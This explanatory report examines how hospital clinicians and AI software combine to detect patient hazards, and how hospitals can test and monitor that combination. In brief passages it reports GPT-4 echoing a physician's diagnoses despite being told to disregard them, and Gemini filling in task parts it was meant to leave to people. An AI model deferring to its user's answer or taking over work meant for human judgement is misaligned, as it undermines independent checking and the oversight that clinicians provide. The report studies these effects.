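That experiment tested the average influence of explanations, which could be zero even if they helped doctors reject bad advice. Festor and colleagues partly addressed this in the simulated ward by tracking the gaze of 19 of their physicians. The physicians looked at the AI's screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but looked no more at the explanations on it. They also did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have recognised a bad dose by comparing it with their own, without working out why the software had recommended it.

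Imaging studies have found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced its prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) concludes that explanations in the Ohio State experiment did not consistently offset the harm from poor predictions.

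Ong, Merle and colleagues warn that detailed or badly calibrated explanations can increase unwarranted trust. A wrong answer may be more convincing when it comes with a fluent reason, which is a particular concern with LLMs because they can produce fluent reasons for anything.

General training in how AI works doesn't solve the problem either, since clinicians can know that LLMs make mistakes and still miss one in a particular case. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians who had taken an AI literacy course were still misled by a model's wrong advice in a randomised trial. The trial studied only trained physicians, so it can't show how much the course helped.

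Training on a particular system's mistakes seems more promising, though nobody appears to have shown that it works. *Do as AI say* (2021), a study of how physicians respond to advice on chest X-rays, proposes that clinicians practise on cases chosen to show where the software is strong and where it is weak, but leaves the design of such training as an open question. In experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians saw 60 outcomes that contradicted the AI and mostly drew no conclusion. This suggests that practice cases should state plainly when the software was wrong, and preferably what the wrong cases have in common. For example, telling nurses that the system often misses patients on beta-blockers, which keep the pulse from rising, gives them a reason to look at a particular patient, which a general warning to stay vigilant doesn't.

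Ong, Merle and colleagues also propose a minimum amount of work without AI, simulations in which the AI fails, and unannounced "surprise breaks" when the software is turned off. Surprise breaks would reveal lost skill and prepare staff for an outage. They are less useful against complacency, because a nurse whose screen has gone dark knows that the AI has stopped monitoring patients and will look harder. A simulation can test complacency if the AI stays on and shows nothing unusual while the mannequin's condition worsens.

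## Which ways of dividing the work find the most hazards?

A hospital can change how many hazards the same staff and software find by changing when the AI's opinion appears or whose answer counts. Researchers have compared these arrangements mostly on written cases and X-rays, so applying the results to a ward requires some inference.

### Who gives an opinion first

A nurse who reads the AI's score before the patient's chart may see in the chart what the score led her to expect. One protection is to have her commit to a judgement first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American physicians who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The AI was GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a physician on a diagnosis.

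In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case, read the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps, and then wrote their own answer. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary references, then pasted in the case and their answer. The AI produced its own analysis and summarized where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, who then had to keep or revise the original answer.

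Physicians averaged 75% with ordinary references alone, 82% when the AI went second and 85% when it went first. The AI alone averaged 87% (the 90% in the paper's abstract seems to be the median). The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better (1.1 to 16), but this was one of several comparisons, and Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory.

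These results don't show that judging first protects accuracy, but the trial was a weak test. Judging first should matter most when the AI is wrong, and an AI that scores 87% is seldom badly wrong, so leaning towards its answer usually helps. The intensive-care physicians who stopped most of the dangerous doses had set their own dose beforehand, whereas the Ohio State participants saw the misleading scores together with the patient's data. But those experiments differed in many other ways, so they can't settle the question. The analysis of 52 health-care studies, which favoured weighing both opinions side by side over handing a case from one party to the other, doesn't settle it either.

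The order also affected the AI. In a random sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 48% of the AI-second cases and 3% of the AI-first cases. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to disregard the physician's answer, but it still seems to have been influenced by it. An AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses is less likely to suggest what the physician overlooked, which is the main reason to consult the AI.

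A hospital can avoid this by running the software before giving it the clinician's opinion, and showing the result only after the clinician has answered. Early warning scores calculated from vital signs and blood tests are already mostly independent of the clinician's opinion, but an LLM that reads the notes isn't, because the notes contain that opinion.

The structured format may explain why physicians in this trial gained 7 to 10 points from the AI, while those in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues gained only 2 from an ordinary LLM on the same cases. But 32% of Goh's participants were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in the newer trial, and nobody in the newer trial used an ordinary LLM.

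Seeing the AI's answer second can also make clinicians more confident in an answer they don't change, which is harmful when they and the AI have missed the same thing. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They changed their rating in 9.7% of readings and changed their stated confidence, usually upwards, in 19.2%. The study had no group that reread the images without AI, so the second look alone may have raised their confidence.

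### Advice only when it is likely to help

AI advice didn't help radiologists on average in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier. But the latest version of the paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. The predictions also improved diagnoses when radiologists were unsure and worsened them when radiologists were confident.

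One cause is the double counting of shared evidence described earlier. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and the radiologist and the AI each put one patient's chance at 30% because of the same faint shadow. The correct estimate is still 30%. A radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent evidence gets about 62% and may start treatment.

Selective display tries to avoid this by showing the AI's advice only when it is likely to help. The simplest version hides suggestions when the AI's confidence is below a threshold. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper about AI that answers questions on medical images, recommends this because clinicians have to verify every suggestion and a wrong one may bias them. Another version asks clinicians for their own judgement and confidence, then shows the advice only if they are unsure. Ramesh and colleagues report from Rajpurkar's talk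 that errors fell by 10 percentage points when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident. Those are the most favourable cases, so the gain over all cases would be smaller.

Alerting clinicians only when they are unsure is a poor way to detect hazards. A nurse who hasn't noticed that a patient is bleeding has no doubts to record, so the software wouldn't alert her when she most needs it. The breast-screening safety net instead alerted radiologists when they had found nothing but the AI rated the images as highly suspicious, which fits the finding that confident predictions help.

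A confidence threshold also makes the absence of an alert ambiguous. The software may have rated the patient as safe, its confidence may have been too low, or it may have had no recent data. A separate "cannot assess" signal would show staff which patients they need to check without the software's help. It wouldn't prevent complacency about patients whom the software wrongly rates as safe.

### Sending each case to one party

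Routing gives some cases to the AI alone and others to the clinician alone. Developers first collect cases with known answers and records of how well the AI and clinicians did on them. They then write a rule, usually based on the AI's confidence, that sends each new case to whichever is more likely to be right. This keeps clinicians from overruling the AI where it is strong and from seeing its advice where it is weak.

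Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best rule for assigning their X-ray cases to a radiologist, the AI, or both. The rule assigned most cases to one or the other alone, because radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own information so poorly. If radiologists had combined the two correctly, the rule would have assigned many more cases to both.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tested a similar rule on part of the same data, covering 159 radiologists and 324 X-rays. The score was one minus the gap between the stated probability and the truth, so giving a sick patient a 70% chance of disease would score 0.7. Choosing the best mode for each case scored 0.025 higher than using one mode throughout, assuming radiologists' time was free. The gain is small, and the test set had only 65 X-rays.

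*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested routing on fact-checking in a larger experiment. In it, 1,501 people judged whether statements were true, each shown with the LLM GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. People were right 73.5% of the time, and copying the AI would have given 73.3%. When the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. When it was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, whereas following it would have been no better than chance.

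Under the best rule, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. In a second experiment with new participants, this worked about as well as predicted. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain cases added almost nothing. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, as the attention account of complacency predicts.

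Routing may add little accuracy as AI improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best routing rule would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The estimate assumes that people would respond to the new AI's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

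A routing rule can also go out of date because clinicians change. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or begun to check it less carefully. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged while others accepted nearly all, so a rule designed for the average radiologist would fit many of them badly.

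In hospital monitoring, giving a case to the AI alone often means that nobody looks at the patient. If the invented hospital let its software clear all 870 patients it had not flagged, it would miss the 9 hazards that only clinicians find, so it could not detect more than the AI alone. Routing could still detect more hazards than clinicians alone, but the hospital would have to use the saved time on the remaining patients.

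### How much of the possible gain people achieved

Shi and colleagues, whose hypothetical perfect chooser scored nearly 13 points above the AI, also tested how much of that gain real assistance and routing achieved. Their 3,957 items concerned AI safety rather than medicine and included spotting deception and checking facts. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers, and each panel's answer was the most common one among its three workers.

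Some workers had no help. Others saw the three most likely answers from Claude Sonnet, an LLM, in random order with a short reason for each. A third group worked with Gemini, another LLM, which divided each task into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table shows how often panels were right. The accuracies on items the AI got right are calculated from the study's other figures.

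| Panel | All items | Items the AI got right | Items the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | about 76% | 36.7% |
| With Sonnet's three answers | 61.7% | about 84% | 20.6% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | about 78% | 36.2% |
| With Gemini's partial answers | 64.5% | about 89% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but workers who saw Sonnet's answers corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. The perfect chooser would have scored 78.0% with the unaided panels and about 72% with the panels that had seen Sonnet's answers.

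Giving workers several answers to choose from did little to help them avoid a wrong one. On the deception items, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, workers who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they may have chosen its wrong answer because it seemed more plausible. Gemini was meant to leave the parts it was uncertain about to people, but on questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the parts, so workers mostly reviewed its answers.

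One of the tasks, judging whether a plan for an AI agent was unsafe, is close to detecting hazards. Unaided panels recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for panels with Sonnet's help and 84.9% for those with Gemini's. Panels with help raised fewer false alarms on the safe plans but missed more of the unsafe ones.

Choosing between answers afterwards was also hard. Either Sonnet or the unaided panel, but not both, was right on 28.2% of items (Sonnet on 15.5%, the panel on 12.7%). A router therefore has to choose correctly on more than 55% of these items to beat Sonnet alone. If it chose correctly on 70% of them, its overall accuracy would be about 69.5%.

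The routers tested fell well short of that and did slightly worse on average than the better party alone, partly because confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right. For a randomly chosen pair of items, one that Sonnet got right and one that it got wrong, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher on the right one about 73% of the time. The same figure for the panel's level of agreement is 64%, and chance would give 50%.

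Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned workers to them at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the results. The workers were not experts in the tasks. The researchers chose datasets on which a test AI scored below 70%, so the possible gain is probably larger than on tasks where the AI makes few mistakes.

### Merging separate judgements

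If the errors of people and AI become more alike when they see each other's answers, a hospital can collect the answers separately and combine them afterwards. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians had already entered 40,762 lists of likely diagnoses. Five LLMs, including GPT-4, each listed five diagnoses for each case.

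Software first gave every diagnosis a code from a standard medical vocabulary, so that two names for the same disease counted as one answer. Each diagnosis then got 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Points counted for more if they came from a source that was more accurate on a separate set of cases. For example, if a physician and an LLM have equal weight, and the physician lists pneumonia first and a lung clot second while the LLM lists the clot first, heart failure second and pneumonia third, then the clot scores 1.5, pneumonia 1.33 and heart failure 0.5, so the clot comes first on the merged list.

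One physician and one LLM together did better than either alone, even though four of the five LLMs were more accurate than the average physician. The LLMs left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and a physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those. Even if a physician listed only 30% of the diagnoses the best LLM missed, combining their full lists would cut the misses from 34% of cases to about 24%.

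Merging physicians' and LLMs' answers works because their errors differ. LLMs agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. Shi and colleagues similarly found a correlation of 0.41 between human and AI errors and 0.60 between the errors of two AIs. When physicians and LLMs answer separately, their wrong diagnoses are spread over thousands of diseases, while their right ones match and get points from both. If the physician has already read the LLM's list, the same wrong diagnosis can get points from both and look confirmed.

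This advantage is smaller when the question is whether a patient has a hazard, because there are only two possible answers. If a nurse and an early warning system both overlook a bleeding patient, no weighting of their answers can correct the mistake. Separate judgements help only when at least one raises an alarm and the hospital acts on it without waiting for the other to agree. Merging ranked lists suits open questions better, such as what is wrong with a patient or which errors a long prescription list contains. In the NOHARM trial, adding all the LLM's recommendations to the physicians' plans would also have improved them.

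Zöller and colleagues regard the gain they found as an upper bound, because the platform chose cases for their teaching value and may have left out very common and very difficult ones. The LLMs date from early 2024 or earlier, and the most accurate of them gained least from adding a physician's answer, so newer ones might gain even less. The study merged only existing answers, so it doesn't show whether a doctor would accept the merged list.

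The same study suggests asking a second clinician only when the first one and the AI disagree. In the invented hospital, the clinicians and the AI disagree about 133 of the 1,000 patients. Suppose the second clinician accepts 60% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, as in the earlier example. The hospital then finds about 35 hazards with 13 false alarms. Checking only the AI's extra alerts, as in that example, finds 38 hazards with 28 false alarms, because every alarm a nurse raises then stands.

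### Which arrangement fits which task

The best-supported way to find the most hazards is to collect the clinician's and the AI's judgements separately, act on an alarm from either, and check the AI's extra alerts quickly. This protects against automation bias and against an AI that echoes the clinician, but clinicians may still become complacent and stop searching. Asking them to record a judgement before they see the AI's output gives them a reason to keep looking, though it takes time that a ward may not have.

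In the table, "tested" means that a study tried something close to the arrangement on that kind of work, whatever the result, and "inferred" means that the evidence comes from other tasks.

| Arrangement | Watching patients | Checking prescriptions | Searching past records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's opinion first | **Tested:** misleading scores led student nurses astray | **Tested:** Shanghai pharmacists removed the AI's false alarms but found no extra errors | **Inferred:** reviewers may adopt the AI's reading of an unclear note |
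| Clinician's opinion first | **Inferred:** nurses rate their concern on routine rounds before they see the score, but urgent alerts don't wait | **Inferred:** a warning appears only after the pharmacist approves an order | **Inferred:** worth the time only for a sample of records |
| AI speaks only when confident | **Tested:** alerts above a threshold had mixed results | **Tested:** Amazon Pharmacy's system withheld doubtful suggestions, and near misses fell | **Inferred:** a low threshold, because reviewers can discard false alarms without time pressure |
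| Each case goes to one party | **Inferred:** unsafe if nobody looks at patients rated low-risk | **Inferred:** software clears simple repeat orders, and pharmacists spend longer on the rest | **Tested:** trigger tools leave unflagged records unread and miss the harm in them |
| Separate judgements, act on either alarm | **Tested in part:** at RWJBarnabas, software alerted the rapid response team directly and staff could still call it | **Inferred:** the pharmacist checks the order before seeing the AI's flags, and someone follows up both sets | **Inferred:** physicians read the flagged records and a random sample of the others |

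## How can a hospital test whether its staff and AI detect more together?

Most entries in that table are inferences from other kinds of work, so a hospital that adopts one of these arrangements needs to test it with its own staff, patients and software. It can first run the software during normal care without showing clinicians the output, and measure how well clinicians and the AI each detect hazards alone. It can then measure both together on past cases, before any alert reaches a ward.

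### Choosing the hazards and an answer key

The hospital has to pick a few hazards that matter on its wards and that reviewers can confirm from records, such as sepsis, opioid overdose and tenfold dosing errors, because nobody can score a test of "patient safety" in general. Each hazard needs a deadline after which finding it no longer counts. Otherwise, a nurse who recognises sepsis when the patient collapses gets the same credit as one who recognised it six hours earlier.

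Incident reports are a poor standard for judging what staff and AI detect because most harm never appears in them. Trained reviewers provide a much better standard, but they still disagree. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* reports 83% to 94% agreement between reviewers using the Global Trigger Tool. Their average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement.

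Two teams can catch some of each other's misses. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* describes two Swedish teams that searched the same 350 orthopaedic records by different methods and together found 160 adverse events in 105 of them. The researchers then compared the lists, and physicians reviewed the events that their own team's method had missed. A hospital can add the AI's alerts to this final comparison, as long as the reviewers finish their own reading before they see the alerts. The clinician who graded an LLM's medication reviews of NHS records could see its answers, and agreed with them so often that seeing them may have influenced the grading.

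Reviewers can't find a hazard that nobody charted, such as confusion that came and went overnight. Bedside staff probably have their biggest advantage over software in detecting these hazards, so a test based on records will tend to understate what staff contribute.

### Running the AI silently

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the software scores current patients as it would in live use, but nobody caring for them sees the result. *The silent trial* describes a failure found this way in an AI built to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. On past data its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.90, meaning it ranked an affected infant above an unaffected one 90% of the time. On new patients in the silent trial the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. The new infants differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the images came in a different format. After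 the researchers corrected these problems, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

For each confirmed hazard, the hospital needs to record when the software would have raised an alert and when staff first acted, to see which came first. Staff actions such as an extra set of vital signs, a phone call or a new order are better evidence of timing than notes alone, because nurses often write notes at the end of a shift.

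A short silent trial gives only a rough estimate of the software's sensitivity. If the software finds 35 of 50 hazards, its measured sensitivity is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 81%. With 200 hazards, the interval would be about half as wide.

The silent period is also a safe time to test how the software handles bad data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends stress tests before live use, with inputs such as scans distorted by metal implants. A hospital could test an early warning system by cutting off its laboratory feed or supplying a blood pressure that is eight hours old, then checking whether the software flags the problem. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS hospital trust that ran chest X-ray software in shadow mode and used the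 results to choose the software's settings and write its safety case.

No formal guidance exists on how to run a silent trial, according to a review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), so hospitals have to decide for themselves how long to run one. They should fix an end date in advance, because once the results show that the software finds hazards that staff miss, keeping its alerts hidden becomes hard to justify.

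### Estimating what both missed

A hospital can also use the silent trial to estimate how many hazards both the clinicians and the AI missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, researchers catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that clinicians find 30 hazards, the AI finds 35, and 21 of these are the same. The AI has found 21 of the clinicians' 30, or 70%. If it finds 70% of all hazards too, then its 35 are 70% of the total, and the total is 50:

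N = 30 × 35 / 21 = 50

Clinicians and the AI found 44 different hazards between them (30 + 35 − 21), so about 6 remain that neither found. With small numbers, researchers usually prefer Chapman's version of the formula, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* sets out:

N = (30 + 1)(35 + 1) / (21 + 1) − 1 = 49.7

The accompanying 95% confidence interval runs from about 43 to 57.

The calculation assumes that clinicians and the AI miss hazards independently. Suppose that the true total is still 50, but they share 25 finds instead of 21 because they tend to miss hazards in the same patients. The simple formula now gives 30 × 35 / 25 = 42. They have found 40 different hazards, so the hospital would conclude that they missed only 2 when they missed 10, and that their combined sensitivity is 95% instead of 80%. The hospital could not detect this error from the confidence interval, which runs from about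 38 to 45 and excludes the true total.

*Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency* applied the same arithmetic to two French sources on kidney injuries caused by drugs. A hospital cohort contained 445 cases, the national database of drug side effects contained 36, and 27 appeared in both. This gives an estimated total of 593 cases, 139 of them in neither source. For injuries acquired in hospital, the sources shared only 8 cases. The estimated total was 364, with a confidence interval from 235 to 494, although the researchers had already found 268 cases. An interval that includes totals lower than the number of cases already found suggests that the overlap is too small to support an estimate.

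*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study from Norway, notes that researchers can't directly test the assumption that sources detect cases independently. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends comparing at least three sources, which gives some indication of whether two of them depend on each other. A hospital could use a trigger tool as the third source, though it reads the same records as the AI and may miss the same things.

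Reviewing a random sample of unflagged records is a better check. In the invented hospital, clinicians and the AI leave about 850 of the 1,000 patients unflagged, and 10 of these have a hazard if the misses overlap. If reviewers read 200 of the 850 records at random and find 2 hazards, the estimate is 8 or 9 missed hazards, but the true number could plausibly be from 2 to 30. Reading all 850 would remove the sampling uncertainty but would take about 140 hours at ten minutes per record. Hospitals could instead read a few dozen a month and pool the results.

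*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) combines random sampling with capture–recapture to estimate how many women in a cancer registry had a recurrence of breast cancer. A random sample alone gave about 160 (113 to 206). Ordinary capture–recapture, which did not correct for wrong diagnoses, gave 178 (139 to 280). Combining the random sample with the larger, less reliable source gave an estimate that agreed well with the sample's and was more precise. Counting false alarms as hazards would similarly distort a hospital's total. If the hospital wrongly accepted 5 of the AI's false alarms, the formula would give 30 × 40 / 21, or about 57 hazards.

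Capture–recapture has to use data from the silent period, before nurses can see the alerts. After that, the alerts lead nurses to many of the hazards they report, so the overlap between nurses and software grows and the estimate of missed hazards shrinks towards zero.

### Comparing three arms on past cases

The silent trial doesn't show how staff behave when they see the alerts. To test that, the hospital can give staff past cases, cutting each record off before the hazard became obvious. Half of the participants see a given case with the AI's output and half see it without, so nobody judges the same case twice. The hospital then compares the hazards found, the false alarms and the time taken for staff alone, staff with the AI, and the AI alone on the same cases.

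A hospital needs many hazards to show that clinicians and AI detect more together than either does alone. In the earlier example, clinicians who reviewed the AI's alerts found 38 of 50 hazards, against 35 for the AI alone and 30 for clinicians alone. By a standard formula for paired results, the hospital would need about 490 hazards for an 80% chance of showing that the combination really detects more than the AI alone. To show that it detects more than clinicians alone, the hospital would need only about 45 to 135, depending on how consistently clinicians find the same hazards each time. The Singapore prescription trial had 91 planted errors, which helps explain why its promising result could have been due to chance.

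Few hospitals could run a test with 490 hazards on their own. If one case in five contained a hazard, the test would need about 2,500 cases. At three minutes a case, reading each once with the AI and once without would take 250 hours. Several hospitals with the same software could share the work, although differences in their staff and patients would make the result harder to interpret. A single hospital can more realistically test for augmentation and separately examine the cases where the AI fails.

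### Cases that the AI gets badly wrong

Morey, Rayo and Woods drew two minimum requirements from their experiment with student nurses, whose judgement collapsed when the AI's predictions were misleading. Ohio State University states them as follows:

1. Evaluate the people and the AI together, not separately.
2. Test them across the full range of AI performance, from strong to weak.

The researchers call their method Joint Activity Testing. The first requirement follows from their finding that nurses judged patients differently when they saw the AI's output, so the separate scores for the nurses and the AI could not predict their combined score. The second requirement concerns averages. In the next table, which also uses invented numbers, the AI flags 35 of 50 hazards and misses the other 15.

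| | Hazards the AI flags (35) | Hazards the AI misses (15) | All hazards (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without AI | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| AI alone | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Staff with AI | 29 | 4 | 33 |

The last column shows that staff found 3 more hazards with the AI, but the middle column shows that they also missed 5 of the 9 hazards they used to find without its help. A hospital that checked only the last column would overlook that loss. If staff searched on their own as they did before, they and the AI would together find 38 hazards, more than the AI alone. Buying more sensitive software would not address this problem.

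The hospital can take cases for this test from the silent trial, which shows where the software was confidently right, where its score was close to the threshold, and where it gave a low score to a patient who then collapsed. The hospital should include more of these missed collapses than occur naturally, report results for each group separately, and weight the groups by their real frequency when it calculates an overall figure. It should also mix the missed collapses with plenty of ordinary cases so that participants don't become suspicious.

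If the software writes text, the test can usefully include drafts that contain errors. Raj Ratwani, who directs the human factors centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, described simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using an AI draft that contained an error. He said about 75% of the physicians missed it, according to Healthcare Innovation's report on the event where he spoke, *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026).

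Morey and colleagues, who are promoting their own method, admit in their AI Frontiers essay that this kind of testing takes expertise and is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. The tests need not be large, since most of the laboratory's projects have had 20 to 30 participants, according to Ohio State University. The researchers also warn against simply patching each failure a test reveals, because no test covers every situation and a patch can introduce new faults. They would rather hospitals used the results to help staff recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

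The available formula for calculating how accurate an AI has to be isn't reliable enough to replace a test, though using it would be cheaper. In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, Tajima (2026) multiplies how often nurses rely on the AI by how often it is wrong. By this formula, novices on complex tasks need an AI that is right at least 89% of the time to keep errors under 10%. But the reliance figures came from online workers who predicted the outcomes of speed dates, and Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative. The formula also leaves out errors from ignoring good advice, so it predicts no errors for a nurse who never uses the AI.

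### Going live in stages

If the results on past cases are good enough, the hospital can turn the alerts on for a few wards at a time, in random order. Wards that are still waiting serve as the comparison, which helps separate the software's effect from that of a flu season or a new staffing rule. Kaiser Permanente's gradual introduction of its system allowed a similar comparison. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* explains that a comparison becomes necessary at this stage because alerts that change what staff do also change what happens to patients, so counting how many flagged patients deteriorated no longer measures how good the software is.

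The hospital should decide beforehand what would make it change or stop the system. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, propose that each stage of the process have a named person in charge, a review schedule, a limit and an agreed response. For instance, if the alerts take more staff time than the ward can spare, the people responsible redesign the alerts or restrict their use, then test again. Lowering the alert threshold may identify more patients but still make care worse if intensive care has no beds for them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin give no numerical limits, arguing that these depend on local conditions, and say that nobody has tested their scheme prospectively.

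Each new version of the software needs some retesting. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had received version updates. Before switching, a hospital can run the new version alongside the old one, without showing staff the new version's alerts, and compare the two. Performance can also decline without an update. In a model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationally, false positives rose over time and a smaller share of alerts were correct.

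### What to track after launch

Four measures cover most of what can go wrong once the system is live, but any one of them can be misleading on its own.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Count rejected alerts, and have reviewers check a random sample of rejected and accepted ones | A high rate may mean that staff are correctly rejecting false alerts |
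| Response times | Time from the alert to a clinician at the bedside | Covers only hazards that the software flagged |
| Misses during outages | Run the software afterwards on the stored data, and check which hazards staff found without it | Staff know that the system is down and may look harder |
| Events in which AI played a part | Compare every serious safety event with the log of alerts | Shows that the AI was wrong or silent, but not whether that caused the harm |

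Software outages are a rare chance to measure what staff can find unaided, and a hospital can plan one for a quiet time. The monthly random sample of unflagged patients should also continue, because it is the only one of these checks that looks for hazards that both staff and the software missed.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study that tracked whether AI advice reached the patient record. In 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, reviewers found harmful recommendations from an LLM in 115 of 1,469 visits. Clinicians kept only about two fifths of these out of the final documentation, and 67 got through. In 118 other visits, the reviewers judged that the system had fully removed an existing risk. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days. A hospital that tracked only patients' outcomes would have missed both the harmful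 recommendations and the removed risks.

Published studies rarely collect such data. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI in use with patients. Only 2 had specified safety outcomes in advance, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI, overrode it or relied on it. The search ended in June 2025, so newer trials may do better. Similarly, *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports on AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, but only 2 evaluated nurses and AI working together live. None examined who was accountable after an AI error.

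### Adding AI to incident reports

Hospitals could learn about AI errors through the incident reporting they already have. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag to its safety reports so staff can mark when an AI was involved. It has also opened an inbox for problems that aren't safety events, and clinicians who understand AI help review the reports. MedStar has a similar flag, but at the event that Healthcare Innovation covered, Ratwani called it a "weak solution" because staff may not connect a problem with the AI behind it. MedStar is working towards regular tests of its AI tools instead.

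A flag works least well when the AI gave no alert, because a nurse who finds a patient in septic shock then has no reason to think of the software. Reviewers can find these cases only by looking up what the system was showing in the hours before. The hospital could attach that record to each serious report automatically.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that reports also include the product and version, the data the AI received, its output, what the user did next, how serious the result was and, where possible, how many times the system was used. Without that last number, a hospital with 5 events in 100,000 alerts looks worse than one with 3 events in 2,000. The same problem affects national figures. Of 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning, 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses, but nobody knows how many patients the devices served.

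### What current rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Morey and colleagues argue in their AI Frontiers essay that Article 14 does not examine how AI shapes people's decisions. For example, nurses could have a clear stop button but be unable to tell when to press it.

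The EU has also postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

In the United States, some decision-support software falls outside the FDA's rules for medical devices. FDA guidance sets several conditions for this, including that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Alarms for urgent conditions generally don't qualify because there is no time for such a review. Seeing the software's reasons is a weak safeguard, though, since the annotations in the Ohio State experiment did little to protect nurses from misleading predictions. The FDA's rules for generative AI are not yet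 settled. The American Hospital Association sent the agency recommendations on possible frameworks in October 2026 (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American health systems, issued guidance on using AI in 2025 and launched a voluntary certification in June 2026. The standards cover governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring performance, and transparency and training (Joint Commission, 2026). Hospitals also need a process for voluntarily reporting AI safety events, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. The certification assesses how a hospital manages AI and does not validate any particular product. A hospital could plausibly earn it without measuring whether its nurses find more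 deteriorating patients with AI software than without it.
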